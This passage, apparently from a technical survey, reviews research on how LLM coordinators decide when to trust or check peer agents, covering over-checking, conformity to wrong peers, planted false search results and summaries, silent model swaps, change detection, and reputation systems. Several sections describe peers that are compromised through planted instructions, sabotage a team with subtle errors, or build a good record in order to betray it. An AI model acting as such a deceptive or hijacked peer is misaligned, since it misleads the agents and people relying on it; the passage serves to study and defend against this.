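| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when D was always right. The evidence for GPT-5.4-mini is unclear because its reduction is reported as statistically significant in Chen's main results but not in the appendix.

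The number of checks measures trust in the whole team, since the other teammates were copies of the same model and were presumably reliable too. Failures by D at the start barely changed how often Sonnet checked. Sonnet made 2.20 checks per game when D was always right, 2.13 when D failed in the first two games and 2.15 when D failed in the first three. It checked more, 2.87 times per game, when D failed in games 4 and 5. That is still far below its 5.30 without memory, so much of the reduction may have come from something other than D's record, such as Sonnet remembering that its own copies were reliable or how to finish a game quickly. The effect of D's record is clearer for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus, which all checked more after D failed in the first game than when D had a clean record.

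### Where suspicion falls and how long it lasts

After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%. D's share stayed at about 25% for Opus and Sonnet, which Chen interprets as re-checking the whole team. Opus's results fit that interpretation because it checked more overall than when D was always right, but Sonnet showed no such increase.

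Opus and Sonnet did single out D when the evidence was stronger. The table shows the share of their checks aimed at D under each schedule, again in games in which D was right:

| Games in which D failed | Opus | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 24% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 53% | 57% |
| 1 and 5 | 37% | 24% |
| 4 and 5 | 27% | 39% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 59% | 45% |

Coordinators were much more suspicious of D after failures in the first two games than after failures in games 1 and 5, although the total number of checks was nearly the same. Simple counting would explain only a little of this difference. Starting from a uniform prior, a coordinator that only counted would on average estimate D's error rate at 42% in the games included in the comparison for the early failures and 39% in those included for the spread failures. Chen suggests that the models remember the games as a short story,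 in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable" while two scattered ones form no pattern.

Clustering isn't the whole explanation, however. Opus was less suspicious after failures in games 4 and 5 than after failures that were spread out, perhaps because D had started well. By contrast, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more suspicious after late failures than after early ones. In the last three games, GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at D if D had failed in games 4 and 5, compared with 82% if D had failed in games 1 and 2. For Gemini, the figures were 43% and 21%. With ten runs per schedule, these differences between models are only suggestive.

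### Why over-checking was deadly

GPT-5.1 scored highest under every schedule, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest. When D was always right, GPT-5.1 averaged 3.80 coins, close to the maximum of four for escaping without a check, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.86. Across the schedules with failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a survival rate of 44%, compared with 74–84% for the other models, and 99% of its deaths came in rounds when nobody volunteered.

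The rules of the game explain much of this. Every round of hesitation kills an agent, while a wrong password kills only the volunteer and lets the others try again. Even GPT-5.1's agents died from indecision 68% of the time. Each check also uses up a quarter of the maximum score. An agent as cautious as Gemini 2.5 Flash might do well at a company that can wait an hour for a clerk to read a contract and would lose $1,000 on a wrong fee. Chen's result is a good argument against requiring constant checks when delay is dangerous, but it doesn't show that agents should generally check less.

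The other models' ranking also depended on how often D failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Sonnet when D was always right (3.79 versus 3.08) but lower after two early failures (1.92 versus 2.71). Chen didn't calculate how much checking would have been best under each schedule, so the study can show that a model responds to its teammates' record, but not whether it responds by the right amount.

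### Testing the size of the response

Chu and Huang could test this because they built scenarios in which a program can calculate the best choice. The 324 scenarios were based on 74 designs, and each scenario included three decisions. The prompt stated all the relevant probabilities and costs, and the models had no tools.

In one scenario, an agent has to complete three jobs: a small one of type X, one of type Y, and a large one of type X. For each, it can delegate to a partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds but reveals nothing about the partner. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at X, which means succeeding 90% of the time, and otherwise succeeds 30% of the time. Failing the last job costs 12, and the backup for it costs 3.5. The best choice for that job depends on the first one:

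1. If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%.
2. A software update then has a 40% chance of resetting its ability at X to good or bad at random, which lowers the figure to 72.5%.
3. The partner would therefore get the last job right 73.5% of the time. Delegating has an expected loss of 3.18, so it beats the backup.
4. If the partner fails the first job, the same steps give a 51% chance of success and an expected loss of 5.88, so the backup is better.

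The result of the Y job should make no difference, because ability at Y is independent of ability at X. Delegating the first job also has a learning benefit of 0.23, because an agent that used the backup for that job would have to use it again at the end.

Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories, with each pair differing only in the evidence about the partner or in the partner's behavior. The best choice differed within 31 pairs and was the same within five. The table compares how often models correctly changed or kept their choice with how often both choices were the best. The last two columns come from the main scenarios.

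| Model | All three decisions right | Changed or kept choice correctly (of 36) | Both choices right (of 36) | Bought a check that wasn't worthwhile (of 32) | Accepted a short-term cost to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 36 | 36 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 36 | 35 | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 36 | 34 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 33 | 29 | 13 | 12 |
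| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 36 | 31 | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 35 | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 32 | 29 | 14 | 3 |

In one pair, an agent had to choose a contract after its partner passed or failed a quality check. The best choice was to keep the basic contract after a pass and pay for a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and a more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. Both adjusted in the right direction but bought too much protection in each case. A test that checked only whether their behaviour changed would have missed this error.

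The scores for DeepSeek and Qwen partly reflect formatting. An unreadable answer counted as wrong and ended the scenario, and at least 41 of DeepSeek's 72 failed scenarios ended that way.

### Useless checks and missed lessons

In 74 scenarios, models could pay to test one of two partners before starting work. The test wasn't worth its price in 32 of them, but every model except GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes bought it anyway. In one example, a test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046, and six of the seven models bought it. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have been useless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision.

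The models ran all but one of those 108 tests on the partner that was certain to stay. They seem to have taken into account that evidence about a lasting partner is more useful than evidence about one that might soon be replaced, but they didn't compare the value of that evidence with the fee.

Some of the same models missed chances to learn through ordinary work. In one of the 15 scenarios in the table's last column, an agent could follow one adviser's route at an expected immediate cost of 1.860 or reserve two advisers' routes for 1.837. An agent that follows one route learns whether that adviser was right, while an agent that reserves two learns only whether at least one of them worked. The extra information from following one adviser lowers the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68, but Sonnet and Haiku both reserved two routes.

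Seven of these scenarios also had a version in which the model could learn about a partner by buying an audit. Sonnet made the right first choice in all seven audit versions and in none of the ordinary-work versions. It apparently buys information when it is labelled as a check but overlooks what it could learn from how it divides up the work. Counting how often an agent checks would not reveal this problem.

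Models also misjudged whom to help. In an assembly task, a model could pay 0.6 to improve either of two partners. Sonnet helped the weaker one, whose success rate would rise more (from 55% to 77.5%), but helping the stronger one would have led to a lower total cost because of how later jobs used the partners' work.

### Why exact probabilities helped little

If a model chooses badly because it misjudges its partner, giving it the correct probabilities should help. Chu and Huang provided these probabilities in 24 scenarios. Among valid answers given after identical histories, 18 of 396 decisions across the seven models went from wrong to right and 10 went from right to wrong. Qwen went from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, mostly because fewer of its answers were unreadable.

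Most of the decisions were already right, which left little room for improvement. Even with the probabilities, the model also had to do the harder part of the calculation, working out what each action would cost, what it would reveal, and how that would affect later choices. None of the 24 scenarios came from the groups that exposed useless checks and missed lessons, so exact probabilities might still reduce those errors.

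In real use, a coordinator also has to estimate the probabilities that these prompts supplied. A strong model can make nearly perfect choices over three steps when it has the rules in writing, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. For the simple checking rule, a few lines of code would let any model do as well.

### Accepting a peer's answer too easily

Chu and Huang's scenarios list checking as an option. More often, a model reads a peer's answer and has to decide for itself whether to doubt it. In that situation, models tend to make the opposite mistake and accept too much.

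*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a test of how past rapport affects a model's reliance on its peers. The model first answers a question alone, then answers again as part of a simulated quiz team, after seeing earlier rounds in which its peers agreed with it between 0% and 100% of the time. Song and colleagues call this percentage the peers' trust level, but it measures agreement with the model's own answers, not accuracy.

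They tested five small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, greater rapport made both good and bad advice more persuasive:

| Peers' current answer | What the table measures | No past agreement | Full past agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most plausible wrong option | Model keeps its right answer | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| The least plausible wrong option | Model keeps its right answer | 73.6% | 51.2% |
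| The right answer | Model corrects its wrong answer | 67.1% | 72.5% |

Rapport therefore lowered the model's accuracy by 13 to 22 percentage points when its peers were wrong and raised it by about five when they were right. Some response to rapport is reasonable, because if the model is usually right, a peer that always disagreed with it must usually have been wrong. But a peer that always agreed with the model was exactly as accurate as the model on those questions, so the peer's record is no reason to prefer its answer when the two later disagree.

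Tests of newer models give similar results, though most don't include a history of answers. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) showed 23 open-weight models a wrong answer that four peers agreed on. On average, the models abandoned their right answers for the peers' answer on 23% of general-knowledge questions they had right, 55% of graduate-level science questions and 71% of short factual questions. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested conformed to some extent, mainly when the peers' answer was close to the model's own. Ten peers were often no more persuasive than five.

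*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites studies in which models adopted wrong answers more often from peers that seemed similar to themselves. If those peers seem similar because they share the model's base model, they are also the most likely to make the same mistakes as the model.

Telling a model to be more independent can make it worse at learning from peers who are right. Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts that asked for an immediate answer, and every one that made models significantly better at resisting wrong peers had this effect. On general knowledge, the strongest published method, which asks a model to reflect on its answer, raised the share of right answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of wrong answers they corrected by 15.3 points. By those figures, it helps only if the model is right in more than about two-thirds of its disagreements with a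 unanimous group. Asking models to reason step by step improved both measures, but only on general-knowledge subjects in which they could work out the answer. On the science and factual questions, it had the same trade-off as the other methods.

Hussain and Nielbo argue that a model can escape this trade-off only with new information. A track record can provide it, if the model gives it enough weight. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by planting wrong answers in web search results and labelling some results with a reliability score. Six models adopted the planted answer 75.4% of the time with no label, 73.7% with a score of 0.95 and 71.5% with a score of 0.10. Lowering the score from 0.95 to 0.10 therefore reduced adoption by only about two percentage points. The models got about 53% of the questions right without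 searching, so they would have done far better to ignore a source that was right only 10% of the time.

In the same study, 14 models used summaries written by another agent, some of which contained a false claim in place of a true one. The models repeated the false claim 40.1% of the time, and 26.8% of the time on items they had got right without help. When the other agent reported on a long document and the models had to answer questions about it, adoption of false claims reached 94.7%. Telling six models to verify conflicting information lowered their adoption of false summaries from 39.0% to 35.2%, without making them less accurate when the summaries were right.

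Noticing a problem often didn't lead to a better answer. In a related test, Yang and colleagues altered the output of a calculator program. When two Qwen reasoning models answered with the altered number, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict 88–96% of the time and the correct number 64–73% of the time. Across the search and calculator tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a planted error included a warning to the user.

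The same model can check unnecessarily in one task and accept answers it should have checked in another. Claude Sonnet 5 chose 29 of the 32 unnecessary checks in Chu and Huang's scenarios, yet it adopted about half of the planted search answers in a smaller test by Yang and colleagues. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a plausible explanation is that models readily choose checks when a prompt offers them and rarely check otherwise. A coordinator can avoid depending on either habit by using ordinary code to apply the checking rule and withhold an answer from the model until any required check is done.

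## When a peer stops behaving as its record predicts

A coordinator that applies the checking rule stops checking B once B's record is good enough. If B then gets worse, its score stays high for a while and the coordinator relies on bad answers. In the swap test described earlier, a change like this roughly halved one model's accuracy.

### What a fall in results can mean

B's owner may have changed its model, instructions or tools. B may be the same as before while its tasks have become harder. An outsider may have taken control of B, for instance by planting instructions in a document that it reads. Or whoever runs B may have built up a good record in order to exploit it. These causes tend to leave different patterns:

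| Cause | When failures start | Which tasks fail | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, instructions or tools | On one date | Often several kinds, while others may improve | Peers that share the changed part get worse too |
| Harder tasks | When the mix of tasks shifts | The new or harder ones | Other peers also do worse on them, and B still passes its old tasks |
| Compromise | On one date, with no announced update | Those the attacker cares about | The errors favour one party or repeat one claim |
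| Betrayal | When cheating pays | Valuable tasks, or ones B expects nobody to check | Small tasks still go well |

An easy way to tell whether B has changed or its tasks have become harder is to give B some of its old tasks again. If B still passes them, the newer tasks are probably harder. The coordinator should reword the old tasks first, because a hostile peer could recognise exact copies.

A peer's record alone often can't show whether a change in its behavior was an accident or an attack. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. Until a coordinator knows the cause of a change, it should keep confidential data and high-stakes work away from the peer. A new run of good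 results is a reason to trust the peer again if the change was innocent, but it is much weaker evidence after a betrayal, because the peer also produced good results before betraying the coordinator.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Peers commonly change for innocent reasons, often while keeping the same name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine companies offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list of which version each general name currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one the company had evaluated.

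Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes from the outside by sending the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each endpoint is one company's service for one model. The researchers recorded the probabilities of the possible first words in each reply and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download but which a hosting company can still alter or run differently. They found no suspected changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

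A later study by some of the same researchers, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), followed 53 cheaper endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The hosting company Together AI recorded one of these changes in its public log: it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the size. Neither study measured whether the changes made the answers worse.

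Some resellers seem to supply a different model from the one they advertise, even from the start. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.8% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A coordinator that had profiled the model through Google would badly overrate a peer that accessed it through one of these resellers.

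An agent can also get worse while its model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code complained for six weeks about its quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes in the surrounding software. One was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour's break. A bug made the software delete it on every later turn as well, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive (Willison, 2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change affected different users at different times. Two coordinators could therefore have had accurate but conflicting records of the same agent.

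A fault that affects only some requests is harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 paper cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a fault like that cut a peer's reliability from 0.95 to 0.5 on 16% of its tasks, the peer's overall reliability would fall only to 0.88.

### The price of a long memory

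Suppose B has been right on 95% of 200 tasks when its reliability drops to 0.5. After n more outcomes, its average over the whole record will be about

(190 + 0.5n) / (200 + n).

This takes 251 more outcomes to fall below 0.7, and B will get about 125 of those tasks wrong.

A fading average, like the score in Σ-Mem, reacts sooner. If it keeps 95% of its value at each step and counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the expected score n outcomes after the drop is

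0.5 + 0.45 × 0.95ⁿ,

which falls below 0.7 after 16 outcomes, or about eight errors.

The price is noise while B is stable. If an average keeps a share γ of its value at each step, its standard deviation settles at

√(θ(1 − θ) × (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)),

where θ is B's true reliability. With θ and γ both at 0.95, this is about 0.035, the same as for a success rate based on 39 outcomes. A *sliding window*, which uses only the latest outcomes and ignores the rest, involves the same trade-off:

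| Method | Outcomes until the expected score is below 0.7 | Standard deviation for a stable peer at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole record, 200 outcomes at the drop | 251 | 0.015 |
| Sliding window of 39 outcomes | 22 | 0.035 |
| Fading average that keeps 95% | 16 | 0.035 |
| Fading average that keeps 90% | 8 | 0.050 |

The window reacts a little more slowly than an equally noisy fading average, but after 39 outcomes it contains nothing from before the drop. The fading average still gives 14% of its weight to outcomes from before the drop.

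A standard deviation of 0.035 is large enough to misrank two good peers with similar reliability. If one is 95% reliable and the other 92%, fading averages that keep 95% of their previous value at each update will rank them in the wrong order roughly 30% of the time, however long the coordinator uses them. Forgetting at a fixed rate makes sense if peers change often and substantially. If they change about once a year, the coordinator discards good evidence every day to prepare for a rare event.

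### Detecting the change

Change detection avoids some of this waste, because the coordinator keeps the full record until it has reason to think B has changed. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) compared two adjacent windows of 24 hourly samples from an endpoint. They reported a change only when the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level. The same comparison works on right-or-wrong outcomes, but 24 of those carry much less information than 24 sets of probabilities.

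The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, needs no fixed window. In a simple version, the coordinator keeps a running total for B. It adds 4 for each wrong answer, subtracts 1 for each right one, never lets the total go below zero, and raises an alarm at 10. The total tends to rise only if B fails on more than a fifth of its tasks. Here B's reliability drops after task 6:

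| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Total | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 10 |

The early failure has no lasting effect because four successes cancel it, but three failures within five tasks set off the alarm. On average, this rule detects a fall from 0.95 to 0.5 after about seven outcomes. If B stays at 0.95, the rule raises a false alarm about once in 1,300 tasks. A fall to 0.85 takes about 64 outcomes to detect. A lower alarm level would detect it sooner but cause more false alarms.

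All of these delays count labelled outcomes. If the coordinator checks one task in ten, seven outcomes take about seventy tasks.

A coordinator that can send requests straight to a peer's model can also test for changes without waiting for failures. With randomness set to its minimum, most prompts always produce the same first word. For a few prompts, two words are almost exactly tied, so repeated requests return a mixture of both. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie. The method in Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 paper finds such prompts and repeats them. Testing an average endpoint hourly would cost an estimated $0.52 a year. About three-quarters of the 131 endpoints searched had at least one suitable prompt.

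*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a peer runs on the model it claims by repeatedly asking it to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the test compares the peer's choices with those of a trusted copy of the claimed model. This takes 250 requests, which cost less than five cents for each of the four models priced. Changed instructions can make the test report a mismatch even when the model is the same. That is a drawback for someone accusing a reseller of fraud, but a coordinator needs to know about changed instructions too.

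*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates some of the limits of these tests. Programs trained to recognise a model by its writing did no better than guessing (about 50%) at telling four models from versions compressed to use less memory. A dishonest provider can also recognise likely test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The tests don't measure B's accuracy either, so B's results on ordinary tasks remain the main evidence of it.

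### Records tied to a version and probation after an update

If the coordinator knows when B changes, it can keep a separate record for each version. Within one version it can use a plain average, which gets more precise over time. If B's owner reverses an update, the old record becomes useful again.

A peer's version has to include its tools, memory and surrounding software as well as its model. A record tied only to the model's name would not have shown any of the three Claude Code changes. The coordinator can identify the version of a peer it hosts by computing a hash of the peer's files, a short code that changes whenever any of them do. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that identifies every deployed model this way and keeps old versions available. For other peers, the coordinator can at least request a dated model version where the provider offers one.

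A new version of an agent usually resembles the old one, so the coordinator should keep some of the old record. It could carry over the old success rate but count it as only ten outcomes. If the old rate was 0.95, the beta estimate starts at α = 9.5 and β = 0.5. If the new version is then right only half the time, its estimate falls below 0.7 after 13 outcomes.

But the estimate starts at 0.95, and the earlier rule stops checking work with a $10 error cost once the estimate reaches 0.9375. The coordinator would therefore never check the new version's work on such tasks, and might never see the 13 outcomes. To avoid this, it needs a *probation*, a fixed number of checked tasks after every update. If the checks catch every error, five tasks have a 97% chance of exposing at least one error by a peer whose reliability has fallen to 0.5, but only a 67% chance if it has fallen to 0.8. Fourteen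 tasks raise the second figure to 96%. A peer that is still 95% reliable will also fail at least once in fourteen tasks about half the time, so a single failure should extend the probation rather than lead to rejection.

### How a written profile hardens

Text profiles need particular care because agents often shorten them by summarising earlier summaries. Suppose the coordinator's notes on B go through these stages:

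1. "B was right on 17 of 20 retrieval tasks from January to March. All three errors came from superseded drafts."
2. "B is good at retrieval but sometimes uses old drafts."
3. "B is reliable for retrieval."

The last line has no counts, dates or exceptions, so nobody can calculate how much a new failure should change it. A model that reads it may well treat the failure as a fluke and write the same line again. An unfavourable verdict can persist in the same way after new successes.

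Written profiles may make it harder to notice when a peer has changed, though the evidence is indirect. Abdurahman and colleagues' agents were worse at recognising that an opponent had become competent when they used written profiles. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, warn that repeatedly compressing a team's conversation can remove details that a judge needs, though they didn't measure the loss. The coordinator can easily avoid this loss by storing counts and dates outside the text and writing each new profile from the original record instead of the previous profile.

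### When betrayal pays

None of these methods stops a peer that behaves well until cheating becomes worthwhile. Suppose good standing earns a peer 1 unit of profit per task, and the peer values each later task at 95% of the one before, perhaps because there is a 5% chance each time that the work will end. Its future profits are then worth

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 19.

A peer can still come out ahead by cheating for a single extra gain of 20, even if it loses all future work as a result. A peer that expects a longer relationship has more to lose. If the chance of continuing after each interaction is 99%, good standing is worth 99. A peer that can return under a new name has less to lose.

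Forgetting old behavior faster doesn't help here. If a fading average keeps 95% of the old score after each task, one fraud lowers a perfect score only to 0.95, and 14 honest tasks recover half the loss. A peer could cheat, recover and cheat again. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, notes that an older system called TrustGuard was designed to counter this alternation. Another, Sporas, adjusted scores more slowly for members with high reputations, which would reduce noise but also protect a trusted member that starts cheating. Making scores fall faster than they rise is a better idea, though Prost points out that it works only if creating a new identity takes some money or effort.

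### Weighting by stakes, limits and random checks

Suppose a peer has completed 200 tasks worth $1 each without an error and is now offered a $20 task. With a uniform prior and equal weights, its estimated reliability is 201/202, or 0.995. If the coordinator weights outcomes by value, the 200 tasks count as ten $20 tasks, and the estimate falls to 11/12, or 0.917. A $0.50 check that catches 80% of errors is worth its cost on a $20 task only if the peer's reliability is below 0.969, so the coordinator would check the work only if it used the weighted estimate.

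If outcomes are weighted by the dollar value of the task, a peer has to do valuable work honestly before it can cheat, but a patient peer can still do that work and then cheat. Weighting also makes the record noisier. In a record of 200 tasks worth $1 each and one worth $100, the large task has a third of the total weight, and the record is about as informative as nine equally weighted outcomes.

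Limiting exposure deals with the temptation directly. In the example, a peer that could never gain more than 19 from one unchecked task would have no reason to cheat, provided that the coordinator found out at once. If outcomes take longer to arrive, the limit has to be much lower. A peer that can cheat on k tasks before the coordinator notices profits if each brings an extra gain of more than

0.95ᵏ / (1 − 0.95ᵏ).

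This is 19 for one task but only about 4.4 for four. The coordinator can split large jobs among peers or pay for checks on them, but these restrictions also apply to honest peers.

Random checks work by making the gain uncertain. Assume that a peer caught by a check gains nothing and loses its standing, and that checks again catch 80% of frauds. The table shows what share of tasks the coordinator would have to check to make cheating unprofitable:

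| Extra gain from cheating | If every fraud comes to light later anyway | If only a check can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 6% |
| 20 | 6% | 64% |
| 100 | Checking every task is not enough | Checking every task is not enough |

Occasional checks are therefore enough for small frauds, and for larger ones if customers or auditors will eventually find them. When a peer could gain a very large amount from fraud, the coordinator needs better checks or a limit on its exposure.

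The checking rate also must never fall to zero. Under the simple checking rule, a peer doing $10 tasks would know that checks stop after its 15th success, and it could then cheat on every later task unless someone else noticed. A small minimum rate of random checks removes that safe period.

Deterrence works only on a peer that responds to incentives. The prospect of losing its reputation and future work may not change the behavior of an agent that has been instructed to sabotage the team or that an attacker controls. Checks and exposure limits can still reduce the damage such an agent does.

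### Teams with hostile members

Ebrahimi and colleagues built a system for teams in which some members try to mislead the rest. Every member starts with a credibility score of 0.5. After each question, a judge gives the team's answer a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates each member's share of the contribution, s. The paper's update rule is

new score = old score × (1 + η × s × r),

where η sets the size of the steps. The coordinator, also a language model, sees the scores when it combines the members' answers.

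The paper's worked examples follow a different rule from its formula. In one, the team fails (r = −1) and the score of a member with a 15% share rises from 0.4593 to 0.4617, although the formula would lower it. The examples fit if s is replaced by s − 1/5, the member's share minus the average share in a team of five, with η at about 0.1. This version gives credibility to members that contributed less than average to a wrong answer, which makes more sense for separating honest members from hostile ones.

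Most of the experiments used a team of five copies of a small model, three of them instructed to introduce subtle errors, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. When team members exchanged messages at random, scores raised a Qwen team's accuracy on school mathematics from 65% to 75.5%, and a Llama team's from 39.5% to 47.5%. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 23 reported comparisons and fell by 7 points in the other. On multiple-choice mathematics and statistics questions, the system's accuracy stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five members were hostile, while the simple methods it was compared with never exceeded 24%.

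A majority vote still did better on the school mathematics questions, even with a hostile majority. This was possible because hostile members sometimes switched to the right answer after talking to the others. The scores also depended heavily on the judge. The Qwen team's accuracy fell by 54% when the judge was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

The hostile members in these tests were hostile from the first question, so the experiments show that the system can identify bad members, but not how it would respond if a trusted member became hostile. The update rule suggests it would respond slowly. If a member with a score of 0.9 began to mislead the team, the team failed every time, and the judge always assigned that member 40% of the contribution, the rule in the examples would lower its score by 2% of its current value per question. The score would take 30 questions to drop below 0.5.

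Weighting members by their confidence in the current answer would avoid this delay, because a good record would not protect a member that starts to fail or lie. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, tested this approach for Byzantine fault tolerance, a system's ability to work correctly even if some members fail or lie. Each member first adopts any neighbour's answer that comes with higher confidence than its own. The team then picks the answer with the highest average confidence.

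When six of the seven members were faulty, the results depended on how confidence was measured. When members stated their own confidence on questions about safe responses, the share with the right answer fell in some networks, in one case from 20% to 9%. When a trained program estimated confidence from each model's internal activity, the share rose from 14% to 100% in the network where all members could communicate with each other. But each test used only ten questions, and the researchers chose them because strong models got them right and weak ones didn't.

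Stated confidence is also easy to fake. Under this rule, one liar that claims a confidence of 1.00 beats six honest members that agree on an answer and each state 0.95. Confidence estimates based on a peer's internal activity are harder to fake, but a coordinator can rarely get them when another company runs the peer.

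## Using what others say about a peer

Most methods so far need a record of the coordinator's own dealings with a peer. In an open market, the coordinator often has none, because most peers are strangers. Reid and colleagues note that some agents already deal with unknown counterparties on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. Repeat business can be scarce too. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analysed 90 days of payments by AI agents for online services and found that about half of the buyer-provider pairs had dealt with each other only once. A coordinator in such a market has to use what peers claim about themselves and what others report about them.

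### A peer's own claims

*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) simulated ten peers whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven stated their quality almost exactly, while three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45. A router that always picked the peer with the highest claim sent every task to one of these three, and got an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random.

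Picking the peer with the highest claim does worse than picking at random when the biggest exaggerator is worse than the average peer. This is plausible on a scale that stops at 1, because a peer at 0.55 has much more room to exaggerate than a peer at 0.95. But when Prakash varied the share of exaggerators, the size of the exaggeration and the number of peers, picking the highest claim did worse than random choice in only 10 of 36 combinations, mostly those in which at least 30% of peers exaggerated by a fair amount.

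A small test with real models is less convincing. The peers were Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a second Haiku that claimed the highest quality but was limited to answers of one or two sentences. On ten reasoning tasks, choosing by claimed quality scored 8.90 out of 10, and choosing at random scored 9.30. Always using Sonnet, the best model, also scored 9.30, so the tasks barely separated good choices from random ones. Sonnet also judged the answers, and model judges tend to favour their own.

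Prakash proposes labelling each quality score with its source: the peer itself, the system's own observations, a third party, or an outside benchmark. A router could then ignore scores that a peer reported about itself. In the simulation, a router that used verified scores reached 0.95, but only because the program gave it the true values. In practice, someone has to verify the scores, and the coordinator has to decide whether to believe the verifier.

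### Discounting witnesses by their past accuracy

TRAVOS, one of the trust systems from the mid-2000s, treats each witness as a source with its own track record. As Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, describe it, an agent assesses a peer in four steps:

1. It makes a beta estimate from its own dealings. If that estimate is precise enough, it asks nobody.
2. Otherwise, it asks witnesses how many of their dealings with the peer succeeded and failed.
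3. For each witness, it looks up earlier occasions when the witness gave a similar report about any peer and the agent then dealt with that peer itself. From those results it calculates ρ, the probability that peers described this way really perform in the reported range.
4. It shrinks the report according to ρ and adds what remains to its own tallies.

The shrinking pulls the report towards the uniform prior, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. If the report alone would give a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the adjusted values are

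0.5 + ρ(μ − 0.5) and 0.289 + ρ(σ − 0.289).

Suppose a witness reports that a peer got 18 of 20 tasks right. With reports sorted into five equal ranges, as in the paper's illustration, this one falls between 80% and 100%. The table shows how much it counts for:

| What happened after the witness's earlier reports in this range | ρ | Successes added | Failures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 dealings went well | 0.68 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
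| No earlier reports | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 of 10 dealings went well | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The adjustment also stops a witness from gaining influence by inventing a long history. Teacy and colleagues show that if an agent simply adds up reports, one witness claiming about 10,000 dealings with a 50% success rate lowers an estimate based on more than 800 outcomes from 0.66 to 0.51. Under the TRAVOS rule, even the good witness in the first row would add only about 17 outcomes if it claimed 18,000 successes in 20,000 tasks.

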